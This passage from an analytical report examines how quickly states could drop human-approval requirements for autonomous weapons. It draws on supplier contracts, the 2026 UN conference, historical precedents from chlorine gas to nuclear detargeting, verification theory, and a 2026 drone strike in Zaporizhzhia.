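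These accounts of the two companies' positions date from the first weeks of the dispute, and court rulings or new contracts may have changed them since. The government's later policy is clearer. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* describes how the June memorandum calls for contract terms that stop a supplier from disabling, degrading or materially modifying a military AI system. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* adds that a supplier may make such changes with the government's prior approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" against the policy, according to Small Wars Journal, and any waiver lasts at most a year.

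These terms would stop a company from switching off a system during a war. They seem less suited to forcing the company to write new software, such as a version without the approval gate. It could still refuse or work slowly, although it might lose the contract if it refused repeatedly.

Whether a supplier's refusal would delay the force depends on what the force already has. If the autonomous mode is already on the weapon, or a configuration file controls it, the supplier may be unable to prevent the change. If the force needs new code and has the source code and the keys to install it, its own programmers can try to write it. Otherwise it has to bring in another company. Shield AI took almost two months to get its software to fly a new interceptor, so a month or more seems a fair estimate for a replacement. A common architecture like the US Air Force's would shorten that.

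The check is probably strongest for a country that buys its weapons abroad. A foreign maker may hold the only copy of the code, and its government may forbid the update. If a Super aEgis II customer wanted the unsupervised mode and could not unlock it alone, it would have to ask DODAAM, the South Korean manufacturer. Ukraine, by contrast, has so many drone makers that one refusal would hardly matter.

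### The UN conference of November 2026

For more than a decade, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 states parties met in Geneva in November 2026 for a review conference. Halfway through, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block any decision.

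*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposed commitment was weakened. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about 2 a.m. on the last night, 21 November, the draft proposed only to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", without settling whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. the draft contained neither, and the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

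Løvold wants a treaty, and his headline blames both the United States and Russia. His account supports this for the months of drafting before the last night, because both countries weakened the text during that time. But all the objections he reports from the final hours came from Russia.

Government experts will keep drafting rules on autonomous weapons until 2028 and then recommend whether they should be binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) ("No agreement to open talks on binding rules for autonomous weapons"). Until then, the convention has no rule on human approval for a state to lift. If the states adopt a binding protocol, it could be legally harder to abandon than any national policy, because leaving the convention takes a year and a state at war stays bound until the war ends, though a state could still break the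 protocol without waiting.

### How quickly each rule could be lifted

The times below are estimates, except for the notice period for leaving the protocol.

| Rule | Status | Who can lift it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | In force unless a revision has changed it | Deputy secretary of defense, by waiver | Hours to days |
| The directive as a whole | Revision ordered in June 2026 | Secretary or deputy secretary of defense | Days if urgent |
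| American legal review of modifications | Department policy | The department's leaders, by changing the policy | Days to weeks |
| Article 36 review | Binds parties to the protocol | Each state, by leaving | One year, or the end of a war if later |
| Senate committee's provisions | Unclear whether they became law | Congress, or an official if the law allows waivers | Weeks to months, or hours by waiver |
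| Five-second minimum | Proposal | A commander, who must notify Congress | Minutes |
| A supplier's terms | Depend on the contract | The supplier, or a government that replaces it | Days if the supplier agrees, otherwise a month or more |
| UN instrument | Experts drafting until 2028 | No one, as there is no rule yet | None |

The directive binds only the United States. Ukraine's reported ban on autonomous targeting of people seems at least as easy to lift, since officials there were already discussing it with defence companies.

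When a change requires technical work, approval adds less time than the table suggests, because officials and lawyers can work while engineers retrain the software. A waiver that takes three days adds nothing to an update that takes three weeks. But if a weapon has a latent mode that already works, no technical work is needed, and approval may be the entire delay. A slower waiver process would make the most difference for these weapons.

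## How long earlier restraints took to abandon

Premise 4 of the argument about speed is that states needed long and visible preparation to abandon earlier restraints. Three dates from each case can test whether the preparation was long: when the government decided to drop the restraint, when its forces first did what they had refrained from doing, and when they first did it well enough to matter militarily. The preparation time is the interval between the first and third dates.

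These dates can be hard to determine because a government may gradually abandon a restraint without ever clearly deciding to, and a weapon may work badly for a year before it works well. The cases below are also famous ones, not a random sample, so they show how slow or fast such a change could be, and why, but not how long it typically took.

### Restraints that took new weapons to break

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, states promised not to use projectiles meant to spread suffocating or harmful gases (*Gas Warfare*, 1914-1918-online). In September 1914 Erich von Falkenhayn, head of the German Supreme Army Command, set up a committee of scientists, industrialists and officers to look into chemical weapons anyway. *From Berlin-Dahlem to the Fronts of World War I* (Friedrich and James, 2017) reports that the committee's first weapons failed. A sneezing powder had no useful effect in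 France that autumn, and tear-gas shells failed on the Eastern Front in January 1915 because the chemical barely evaporated in the cold.

Falkenhayn then turned to lethal gas. The chemist Fritz Haber proposed chlorine, which is heavier than air and sinks into trenches. He would have preferred to fire it in shells, but the army needed to save ammunition, so he suggested releasing it from steel cylinders and letting the wind carry it. The attack came about three months later:

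1. In January, volunteers trained near Cologne to move and protect the cylinders.
2. In February, they reached Ypres in Belgium, posing as disinfection crews, and began digging the cylinders into the trenches. According to Universität Stuttgart's *First application of chlorine gas in Ypres on 22 April 1915*, they could work only at night because they were so close to the enemy.
3. On 11 April, they finished the installation. It had 5,730 cylinders, along about 6 km of front.
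4. They then waited for the wind. In all, they called off seven attempts.
5. On 22 April, they released 150 tons of chlorine, which reportedly killed about 1,000 soldiers and injured about 5,000.

Germany's chemical industry already made chlorine, so manufacturing probably caused little of the delay. Most of the time went on training, digging and waiting for suitable weather. The gas opened a gap in the enemy line, but the army made little use of it because its commanders had doubted that gas would work and had kept too few reserves to push through. Britain had no chlorine weapon ready and took five months to reply with its own, at Loos in late September.

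Britain took longer to build a bomber force that could destroy cities. In June 1938 the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told Parliament that deliberate attacks on civilians were illegal, that bombers had to aim at military targets they could identify, and that crews had to take reasonable care to spare civilians nearby. When war came, the air force could have done little harm even without these rules. Bomber Command dropped 33 tons of bombs in the first six months, according to Davis (2006) in *Bombing the European Axis Powers*.

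On 15 May 1940, with German tanks advancing into France, the British cabinet authorised attacks on oil and railway targets east of the Rhine, and 99 bombers flew that night. On 16 December the air force first tried to burn out the centre of a German city, Mannheim, three days after the War Cabinet approved the raid. The first attacks followed the decisions within hours or days, but they achieved very little. Crews often could not find their targets at night. By the end of 1941, Bomber Command had dropped only 5 percent of its eventual wartime tonnage and lost an aircraft for every 32 tons.

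Britain's bomber force lacked equipment and skills that an order alone could not supply. Work on four-engine bombers had begun in 1936, but squadrons were only starting to receive them in numbers in 1942. Airfields needed concrete runways. Gee, a radio aid that let navigators work out their aircraft's position, entered service in March 1942. The air force also reorganised its crews that spring so that one man could specialise in navigation and another in bomb aiming. On 28 March, 204 bombers burned the old centre of Lübeck, and on 30 May, 940 attacked Cologne. The commander, Arthur Harris, had to use instructors and students from his training units to get that many aircraft into the air.

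The preparation time depends heavily on which decision it is counted from. The raid on Lübeck came 22 months after the cabinet's order of May 1940 and 15 months after the approval of the Mannheim raid, but only six weeks after area bombing became Bomber Command's top priority on 14 February 1942. *The Road to Total War* (1969), a study for the RAND Corporation, argues that Britain never really made a single decision, because Bomber Command moved towards attacks on whole cities through a series of responses to the practical problems of night bombing, and the 1942 policy ratified what it was already doing.

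December 1940 seems the fairest starting point, since that was when the government first approved burning a city. The six-week figure, which counts from the formal decision in February 1942, is still instructive because it leaves out nearly all the preparation. By that February Britain had been building its bomber fleet for almost six years, and for much of that time its own rules forbade the attacks for which it later used the fleet. An army that tests target-recognition software while its operators still approve every strike is in a similar position.

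Even Lübeck is a generous choice for the first effective use, since Davis reports that the city's production was back to 80 or 90 percent of normal within a week.

Battleships took longest. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited a battleship to 35,000 tons and its guns to 16 inches. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, which freed it from the limits at the end of 1936. Its navy then built the *Yamato*, which weighed about 65,000 tons and had 18-inch guns. No Japanese yard could build such a ship at first. Weapons and Warfare's *Yamato 1941 Part I* (2020) describes extensive work on the shipyards at Kure, Nagasaki and elsewhere, including new heavy lifting gear. According to dates Chen compiled for an online database of the war, workers laid the keel on 4 November 1937 and launched the hull in August 1940. The navy commissioned the ship on 16 December 1941, seven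 years after Japan gave notice and four after work on the hull began.

The *Yamato* also casts doubt on the "visible" part of premise 4. The US Navy knew by 1942 that Japan was building at least two new battleships, but it assumed they weighed 45,000 tons and carried 16-inch guns. It learned the real figures only after the war.

### The year built into the Iran deal

Nobody had designed the delay in these wartime cases, but negotiators did design one for the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. They measured success by breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it stopped observing the limits. Breakout time had been two to three months before the talks, according to the Arms Control Association (2021). The deal was meant to raise it to at least a year and keep it there for a decade. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the National Security Council under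 President Obama, said a year would give other countries time to organise a response.

The deal produced a breakout time of a year through physical limits, though it did not mention a year. Breakout time depends on the number and quality of a country's centrifuges, and on how much uranium it has already enriched and to what level. Weapons-grade uranium contains about 90 percent of the isotope uranium-235. The deal let Iran keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges work on, enriched to 3.67 percent. To make a bomb, Iran would have had to start from that stockpile with fewer centrifuges.

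After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran gradually exceeded these limits, and its breakout time shrank to three to four months by December 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2024) records that by March 2022 American officials put it at as little as a week, because Iran had better centrifuges and a stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. Most of the work of enrichment comes at the low levels, so uranium at 60 percent needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

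A week's breakout time covered only the production of enough uranium for a bomb. American officials estimated in 2022 that Iran would need about another year to turn the uranium into a working weapon, since it seemed to lack a viable design and a system for setting off the explosives evenly. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, told Congress in 2023 that this step would take "several months". Iran could work on the weapon while producing the uranium, so under the deal, when breakout time was about a year, the whole project would also have taken about a year. These figures predate the Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and do not describe its position now.

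Disabling an approval gate might take a minute, but this is likewise only the shortest step in removing human approval. Quoting that minute as the preparation time would exaggerate the danger.

### Restraints that ended with an order

Before the Second World War, treaties required a submarine, like a surface warship, to stop and search a merchant ship and see to the safety of the people on board before sinking it. At 5:52 p.m. in Washington on 7 December 1941, Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, ordered his forces to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare," which allowed American submarines to sink merchant ships without warning. According to Morgan's (2016) review of *Execute Against Japan*, the order came about four and a half hours after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor.

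The navy had planned the order in advance and did not have to build anything before sending it. HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, another review of the same book, traces the planning to December 1940. By September 1941 Stark and his chief planner had resolved to give the order as soon as war broke out, without waiting for Japan to break the rules. On 27 November Stark told the commander of the Asiatic Fleet, Admiral Thomas Hart, to expect the order. The change took hours, whether or not Hart waited for it. The book's author believes that Hart went ahead more than three hours before Stark's order, while HistoryNet's reviewer checked the message form and thinks he waited.

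The results were poor for a long time. Holwitt (2009), in *Execute Against Japan*, the book that both reviews discuss, counts 180 Japanese ships sunk by American submarines by the end of 1942. German submarines sank as many Allied ships in two months of 1942. The main cause was the torpedo, which ran too deep, exploded too early or hit without exploding. The navy's weapons bureau had never tested the warhead live, partly to save money and partly to keep it secret, and when crews complained, the bureau blamed their aim. Submariners did not have reliable torpedoes until October 1943, 22 months after the order. Sinkings rose to 335 in 1943 and 603 in 1944.

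Only part of the 22-month delay came from abandoning the restraint. The torpedoes failed against warships too, so the navy would have had the same trouble under the old rules. But the change also forced commanders to work out new tactics in combat. Dick Voge, who commanded a submarine when the war began, wrote that neither training nor indoctrination had prepared crews for unrestricted war. The campaign still had some success in 1942, when Japan lost more merchant tonnage than it built. It probably became militarily useful within months and reached full strength after about two years.

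The US Navy never changed its written rules to match its conduct. When it reissued its instructions on the law of naval war in April 1944, more than two years into the campaign, they still required submarines to follow the treaty. The crews of the first submarines to leave Pearl Harbor had needed written authority to disregard it. Throughout the war, an outsider who relied on the published instructions would have misjudged the navy's conduct.

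Germany's air assault on London also began soon after Hitler lifted his ban on bombing the city. On 24 August 1940 a few German aircraft bombed London by mistake, and Britain bombed Berlin the next night. Davis writes that Hitler had withdrawn the ban by 30 August, and the assault began on 7 September, about eight days later. The Luftwaffe could move this quickly because it was already attacking British airfields from bases captured in France and the Low Countries a few months earlier.

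The Luftwaffe switched to London quickly and bombed it heavily, but this did Germany little military good. The switch relieved the pressure on Britain's fighter force, which had been losing aircraft faster than factories could replace them. According to the RAND study, Hitler wanted to frighten Britain into a settlement without invading, and that failed as well. Preparation time is easy to measure here only if an "effective" attack is one the bombers could carry out, whether or not it achieved its purpose.

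The date of the American missile test of August 2019 is misleading because it makes the abandonment of this restraint look just as quick. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the United States and Russia from having, producing or flight-testing ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, as Adamczyk (2019) notes in *U.S. military tests ground-based cruise missile*. Sixteen days later, on 18 August, the Pentagon fired a missile more than 500 km from a launcher on a Californian island.

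But the United States had given six months' notice in February that it would leave the INF treaty, and in March Pentagon officials said that they would test a missile once the treaty was gone, according to DW's *US tests first cruise missile after treaty pullout*. *US Conducts Post-INF Ground-Launched Missile Test* (Dahlgren, 2019) identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk fired from a Mk 41 launcher, both of which the US Navy had used on ships for decades. The treaty had allowed them at sea, so the Pentagon only had to put them on land.

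Fielding a force also takes much longer than running a test. DSIAC's *DoD Conducts Ground Launch Cruise Missile Test* (2019) reproduces the Pentagon's statement that the test data would help to develop "future intermediate-range capabilities". The US Army received its first battery of land-based Tomahawk launchers only in late 2022, nearly four years after the notice. The sixteen days therefore measure how fast the Pentagon could show that it no longer accepted the limit. An army that filmed one drone attacking without human approval would show much the same thing.

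### Restraints that were settings

In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their long-range nuclear missiles at each other. This restraint was set in the missiles' computers, so it is the closest precedent for an approval gate. The agreement, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting*, set a deadline of 30 May and committed the two countries to no longer running their forces day to day "in a manner that presumes they are adversaries."

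To do this, engineers left three of the four American missile types, the Trident I, Trident II and Peacekeeper, without target data. The Minuteman III had an older computer that needed a target at all times to stay aligned, so the Air Force gave it points in the open ocean. Crews could restore the real targets without building anything, moving a warhead or opening a silo, and the Federation of American Scientists estimates that this would take "seconds to minutes".

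Neither country could check that the other had detargeted its missiles. The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting* noted that outside observers were not allowed to confirm the new settings, and that Russian commanders seemed quite unconcerned about the change. Critics cited by the Arms Control Association said the agreement had no practical military value because crews could reverse it so fast. Its defenders replied that it was a useful symbol and that a missile launched by accident would at least miss its target. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command at the Brookings Institution, disagreed about Russian missiles, which he believed would return to their wartime targets if launched by accident.

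The Moscow Times' *Nukes Without Targets* describes a proposal to make the setting verifiable by putting tamper-proof tags on each missile's computer, which the other side could read remotely by satellite. This might have worked for missiles on land, but would have been very hard to use on submerged submarines. The two governments did not include it in the agreement.

More than thirty years ago, there was already a restraint that its owner could reverse in a minute, across a whole force, without outsiders seeing. This mattered less than it might have because a missile with its targets restored still needed a human order to launch, and both governments had overwhelming reasons not to give one.

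De-alerting nuclear forces means making them less ready to fire, and the time needed to reverse it depends on how it was done. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 ageing Minuteman II missiles off alert. Maintenance crews went to each missile silo and opened a safety switch that stopped the engines from igniting. To put the missiles back on alert, crews would have had to visit the silos again, which would probably have taken hours for one missile and days for all of them. Loading the bombers' weapons and putting their crews on standby would have taken perhaps a day or two.

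How quickly a country can abandon a restraint depends on how the restraint was imposed, as a mistranslation in 1997 shows. In the White House's English version of a pledge to NATO, Boris Yeltsin said Russia would remove the warheads from its missiles. According to the Jamestown Foundation, officials in Moscow said he had meant that Russia would take the missiles off combat alert and replace their targeting programs with "zero flight missions". Crews can reload a targeting program in minutes. Returning warheads from storage elsewhere would probably have taken weeks or months, with convoys and cranes at every site.

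Uploading, or putting stored warheads back on missiles, has become a realistic possibility. The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and both kept others in storage. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no treaty limit on either arsenal. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* records that Vladimir Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep the main limits for another year. Donald Trump did not take up the offer, and after the expiry his administration called for wider talks that would include China, as the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports.

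Each American Minuteman III carries one warhead but can carry up to three, so the missile has a latent capability. The War Zone's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* mentions loading more warheads as one option for the United States. According to Developments Today's *Post-Treaty Nuclear Posture Shift*, the Air Force says it has kept the training and ability to load them and to make all 76 of its B-52H bombers nuclear-armed again, if the president orders it. The article is a thin source, but one would expect the Air Force to maintain these abilities.

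Uploading takes time even when a country already has the warheads and missiles, because crews have to bring warheads out of storage and work on one missile at a time. Analysts quoted in Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* expect that each side could add hundreds of warheads "within a few years". Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, warned senators of a "rapid upload campaign" by Russia. These views are compatible if "rapid" means rapid by the standards of nuclear forces, where a new missile can take more than a decade. The pace depends on crews, vehicles and hours of work, so a presidential order can speed it up only so far.

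### The timings compared

The times for alert status are estimates. For the nuclear cases without dates, the times are how long the change would take if a government ordered it.

| Restraint | Decision | First use or test | First effective use at scale | What the state had to build or do | Time from decision to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, Germany | January 1915 | 22 April 1915 for chlorine | 22 April 1915 | Train gas units, install 5,730 cylinders | 3 months |
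| Bombing cities, Britain | 13 December 1940 | 16 December 1940 | 28 March 1942 | Heavy bombers, runways, navigation aids, trained crews | 15 months |
| Bombing London, Germany | By 30 August 1940 | 7 September 1940 | 7 September 1940, with little military gain | Nothing new | About 8 days |
| Battleship limits, Japan | December 1934 | *Yamato* enters service, 16 December 1941 | No clear case | Larger shipyards, then the ship | 7 years to enter service |
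| Bomb material, Iran | None | None | None | Enrich uranium from a small stock | At least 1 year under the deal, about 1 week by 2022 |
| Sparing merchant ships, United States | September 1941, ordered on 7 December | December 1941 | Some effect in 1942, full effect from late 1943 | Working torpedoes, new tactics | Months, or 22 months from the order for full effect |
| INF Treaty, United States | February 2019 | 18 August 2019 | First battery in late 2022 | Land-based launchers and units to use them | Nearly 4 years to field |
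| Detargeting | None | None | None | Reload target data | Seconds to minutes |
| Taking forces off alert | None | None | None | Change a setting, visit silos or load bombers | Minutes to days |
| Stored warheads | None | None | None | Move and fit warheads, one missile at a time | A few years for hundreds |

Premise 4 is false as a general claim about history. Germany began the mass bombing of London about a week after Hitler lifted his ban, and the US Navy gave up a treaty rule in an afternoon. The changes in the table that took years did so mostly because a state did not yet have the equipment it needed, such as ships, heavy bombers or land-based launchers. When a state already had the weapon and was only refraining from one use of it, the change was quick, although the results could still be poor.

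Dropping human approval would be much faster than building a battleship or a fleet of heavy bombers. For a weapon with a working autonomous mode, it would also be much faster than preparing the gas attack at Ypres, but it would not clearly be faster than the order to American submarines. For less ready weapons, it might be no faster than preparing the gas attack. A strike drone that has only lock-on guidance would need an estimated one to six months before it could hunt by itself over a cleared strip of front, and the German army needed three months to prepare chlorine.

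Treaties on warships, missiles and uranium limited what a state could have, while the rules on submarines and the ban on bombing London limited what its forces could do with weapons they already had. Requiring human approval is a limit of the second kind, which an order has always been enough to lift. Comparing it with limits on possession makes software look more unusual than it is. Submarines are a fairer comparison, because they carried the same torpedoes before and after the 5:52 p.m. order.

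### What is new about software

An order can permit an attack without making forces better able to carry it out. Stark's message reached the fleet within hours and allowed every submarine to attack merchant ships, but it could not fix torpedoes that failed to explode or captains who were too cautious. The fleet became more effective over the next two years, as staff officers tested torpedoes against underwater cliffs and fishing nets and younger commanders replaced the old ones. With drones, a single software update can both remove the approval gate and install a better model for recognising tanks, and every compatible drone that loads it gets both changes at once.

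In none of the historical cases did a software change alone give a weapon a new ability. Detargeting was the closest case, but reloading a target added nothing to what the missile could do. Britain authorised the burning of cities more than a year before it had the means, and it had to build each bomber and runway and train each navigator. If the drones already have the necessary sensors and processors, that gap could shrink to the time needed to write and test one new version of the software.

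The delay between deciding to remove human approval and removing it would disappear only for drones that can already run the software needed to operate without it. For drones that need new hardware first, technicians would have to fit parts one drone at a time, much as they do when adding warheads to missiles.

Skipping the tests would also risk leaving faults undiscovered. The American torpedo had at least three separate faults, and the navy discovered them slowly because it had never fired a live warhead in a trial. A force that removed approval in a hurry could make the same mistake with a recognition model and send the fault to every drone in one night. It might send out a corrected version just as quickly, but only after somebody had worked out what was wrong. Lockwood, the admiral who finally fixed the torpedoes, had crews who returned and told him they had hit a ship and heard no explosion,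 whereas a drone that attacks without a link and destroys itself sends back no such report.

Software also reduces the number of people who have to go along with the change. Much of the German high command detested gas at first, and the attack at Ypres had no reserves because commanders doubted the weapon. Holwitt found no evidence that Stark consulted the president or the navy secretary before the US Navy dropped its restraints on submarine attacks, although HistoryNet's reviewer thinks it unlikely that Roosevelt knew nothing. Very few people may therefore have made the decision, but thousands of submariners had to carry it out, which they did willingly after Pearl Harbor. If human approval is removed from drones, operators no longer have to consent to each attack. Launch crews can still refuse, but they would have to do so before anyone knew what the drones would hit.

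Finally, more states could make such a change. Only a few governments had nuclear missiles to retarget in 1994, and they had spent decades working out how to avoid using them. Lock-on modules are cheap, and many companies build the drones that carry them. Theorists disagree about whether a limit that everyone can drop quickly is less stable than one that takes years to break. The 1994 agreement offers little evidence, because neither side had much to gain by restoring its targets before it meant to launch.

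## Whether outsiders could see the change

Premise 3 of the argument about speed includes the claim that a state could drop human approval without outsiders noticing. Under the 1994 detargeting agreement, neither government could verify the other's compliance, because neither could read the other's missile computers. Drones used in a war give outsiders more evidence, because they attack in the open and some crash without exploding.

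### The software switch

Gubrud and Altmann (2013) describe the problem in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on military robots. They write that a ban on all armed vehicles without crews would be easy to check, because inspectors could visit bases and look for vehicles with no room for a person. A treaty that allows remote control and forbids only autonomous attack is much harder to check, because the difference may lie entirely in the software.

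Gubrud and Altmann wrote that converting a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch" if the weapon already finds, tracks, groups and ranks its targets, and manages the attack once somebody gives the signal. They expected that remotely controlled vehicles with good sensors and general-purpose computers might eventually need only new software to become autonomous. They also saw a significant risk that states would secretly prepare autonomous options for weapons they had declared to be under human control.

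Gubrud and Altmann called it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option, and thought that states would find the attempt far too intrusive anyway. An inspector who reads a drone's code and finds no way around the approval gate still has to establish that the code is complete, that every other drone runs the same version, and that no other version is stored on a server. Even then, an update could change the software the next day. For a weapon like Patriot, the inspection would be pointless, since everybody knows that it has an automatic mode and the only question is whether the crew is using it. Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed using a recording device to check each attack afterwards.

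They added, however, that powerful autonomous weapons will probably need extensive development and testing in which the weapons actually operate autonomously, and that a state would struggle to hide such a large programme, especially one that broke a treaty.

This argument works well for a swarm designed to attack major weapon systems, one of the cases that worried Gubrud and Altmann most, but it is weaker for a quadcopter that hunts trucks over a cleared strip of front. A force can collect much of the evidence it needs on flights where a person still approves every strike, and an outsider would see only ordinary missions. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that autonomous tests might take place under human supervision, which is also how a state with no intention of cheating would run them. Small trials can stay secret even in a closely watched war. The reported Ukrainian test with ten drones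 took place around mid-2024, but its first public mention came on 10 June 2026, according to Small Wars Journal.

States keep some bans that nobody verifies, and Gubrud and Altmann cite those on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. But they also say the need for verification depends on a weapon's military significance, and a drone that keeps working under jamming is far more useful to an army than a blinding laser.

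### What inspectors would learn

A state could make cheating easier to catch by opening its bases, factories and code to inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states seldom do this. An inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal so much that it gives the monitoring side too large a military advantage. If every such inspection would do so, no deal is possible.

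Their historical cases illustrate both requirements. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War although it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The naval treaties worked better because spies could check the building of large warships without inspectors. Spying still had limits, and after Japan left the treaties, the United States misjudged the *Yamato*'s size.

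Coe and Vaynman also built a mathematical model. In slightly simplified notation, a state that admits no inspectors will keep a deal only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

- *S* is the surplus that the two sides can share by avoiding an arms race or war.
- *G* is what a cheat gains by arming successfully, compared with being caught and punished.
- *k* is the cost of trying.
- λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds in a given period.
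- τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- δ is the weight a state gives to the next period.

The left side is the cheat's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain. The expression in square brackets is the chance that the other side finds out. It includes λ by itself because, in the model, everyone learns of successful arming at once.

That assumption is reasonable for a fleet of bombers, but not for a software setting. Outsiders may not notice that a weapon has an autonomous mode, or even that a force is using it. Changing a setting also costs almost nothing and nearly always works, so *k* is close to 0 and λ is close to 1. If everyone learned of the change at once, the deal would hold whenever *S* was at least as large as *G*. If outsiders noticed only 5 percent of successful changes, *S* would have to be about 20 times *G*. This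 is a rough extension of a model that Coe and Vaynman designed for slower kinds of arming, but it shows how much their result depends on successful arming being visible.

Inspections would raise the chance of detection, but inspecting weapons code carries an unusually high security risk. The code may show which objects a drone recognises, the confidence level required for an attack, and what the drone does when its link fails. An enemy could use this information to build better decoys, disguise its trucks or time its jamming to disrupt the software. The code could reveal how to defeat every drone that runs it, while a visit to a base might reveal only where one unit parks its tanks. Frequent updates would limit the damage by making the inspected code out of date, but they would make the inspection's findings out of date just as fast.

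Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have since compared 24 military technologies to find out which ones states can control by agreement. They look at "distinguishability", which is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and "integration", which is how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need more access when the uses are hard to tell apart, and that access reveals more secrets when the technology is widespread. Vaynman and Volpe find that states have reached almost no agreements on technologies with both problems, which include drones and cyber weapons.

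Vaynman and Volpe compare military with civilian uses, while the approval gate separates two military uses of the same weapon. Their tests still apply, and human approval does badly on them. A warship differs from a cargo ship in size, shape and materials, but a drone that waits for approval can look exactly like one that does not, come from the same factory and carry the same software. Vaynman and Volpe also consider how fast a state can convert a technology from one use to the other, which may take seconds for a drone with both modes. Outsiders might get a clue only from how an army deploys its drones, for example if it starts to launch them without operators nearby.

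Nuclear technology is a more hopeful precedent. Its peaceful and military uses are also hard to tell apart, but it has few other uses, so states have accepted intensive inspections without exposing the rest of their armed forces. Similar inspections might be possible if engineers separated the approval gate from the rest of the weapon, since inspectors could then examine the gate without reading the recognition software. Vaynman and Volpe don't claim that technology alone determines whether states reach agreement.

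### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap drone that looks like a model aeroplane, flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, it failed to clear a block of flats, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

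Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported that people had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, but that it chose its exact target by itself once it got close. He based this on interviews with Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence point by point:

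1. The Molniya drones that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
2. The drone that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting radio signals.
3. The drones contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer from the American company Nvidia that can run recognition software and costs a few hundred dollars.
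4. The computer was not encrypted. Investigators found terrain images, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that showed what types of object it had been trained to attack. Propane tanks were among them.

The missing antennas are the most important part of this evidence, because if the drone had neither a radio link nor a cable, nobody could have chosen a target after launch. The computer proves little by itself, since a drone can use one only to navigate or to follow a target that an operator has chosen. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) notes that Ukrainian intelligence found the same model of computer in a Russian cruise missile. The list of objects shows what the drone could recognise but not who chose the target.

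Some doubts remain. The drone hit a wall, so its final target had to be inferred, and Kramer writes only that it was "most likely propane tanks". Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, are the source of what is known about the code. Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from photographs that reporters took inside two other drones. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

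It is also debatable whether the drone selected its own target. If the target was the petrol station, a person chose it and the software only picked the point to hit, much as some homing missiles do, but if the target was a propane tank, the software chose it. Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS researcher, believes the software chose the target, and told Kramer that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects." Both descriptions could be accurate, and in either case a person had narrowed the choice to one small site.

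The public learned on 24 August, 49 days after the strike, that an autonomous drone had caused these deaths. The New York Times published Kramer's report that day, and *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) summarised it. Ukrainian specialists had recognised the danger earlier. On 1 July, five days before the strike, InternetUA reported a warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister who is known as Flash. He called it "a bad sign" that a Molniya with a camera and a computer but no control antenna had attacked a Ukrainian site.

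Two days later, Beskrestnov said that Russia was using an autonomous Molniya drone on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia (Zakharchenko, 2026, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*). Ukraine says that the Russian tests there began in May. The drones were therefore detected one to two months after the tests began, or sooner if Ukrainian forces had noticed them before Beskrestnov spoke publicly.

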